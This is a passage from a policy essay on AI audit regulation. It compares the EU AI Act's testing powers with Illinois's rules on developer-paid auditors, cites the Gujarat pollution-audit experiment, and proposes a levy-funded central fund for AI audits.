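The European Union's AI Act comes closer to compulsory testing. It allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to a model, including its source code. Amodei wants American law to require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

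In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which brings back payment by the tested company. The law limits the conflict of interest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer and that the fee can't depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes a strict report could hire a different auditor the next year. Few companies are large enough for the law to cover, so an auditor may have few clients, and one with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

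An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this danger is real. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made all these changes at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone.

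A legislature could set up a similar fund for AI audits. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would bring in at least $500,000 a year from each developer that Illinois covers, so ten developers would together pay at least $5 million. The developers would still pay for the audits, but none could choose its auditor or withhold the fee. The legislature could cut the fund in any budget, a risk that Germany removed for Stiftung Warentest by giving it an endowment.
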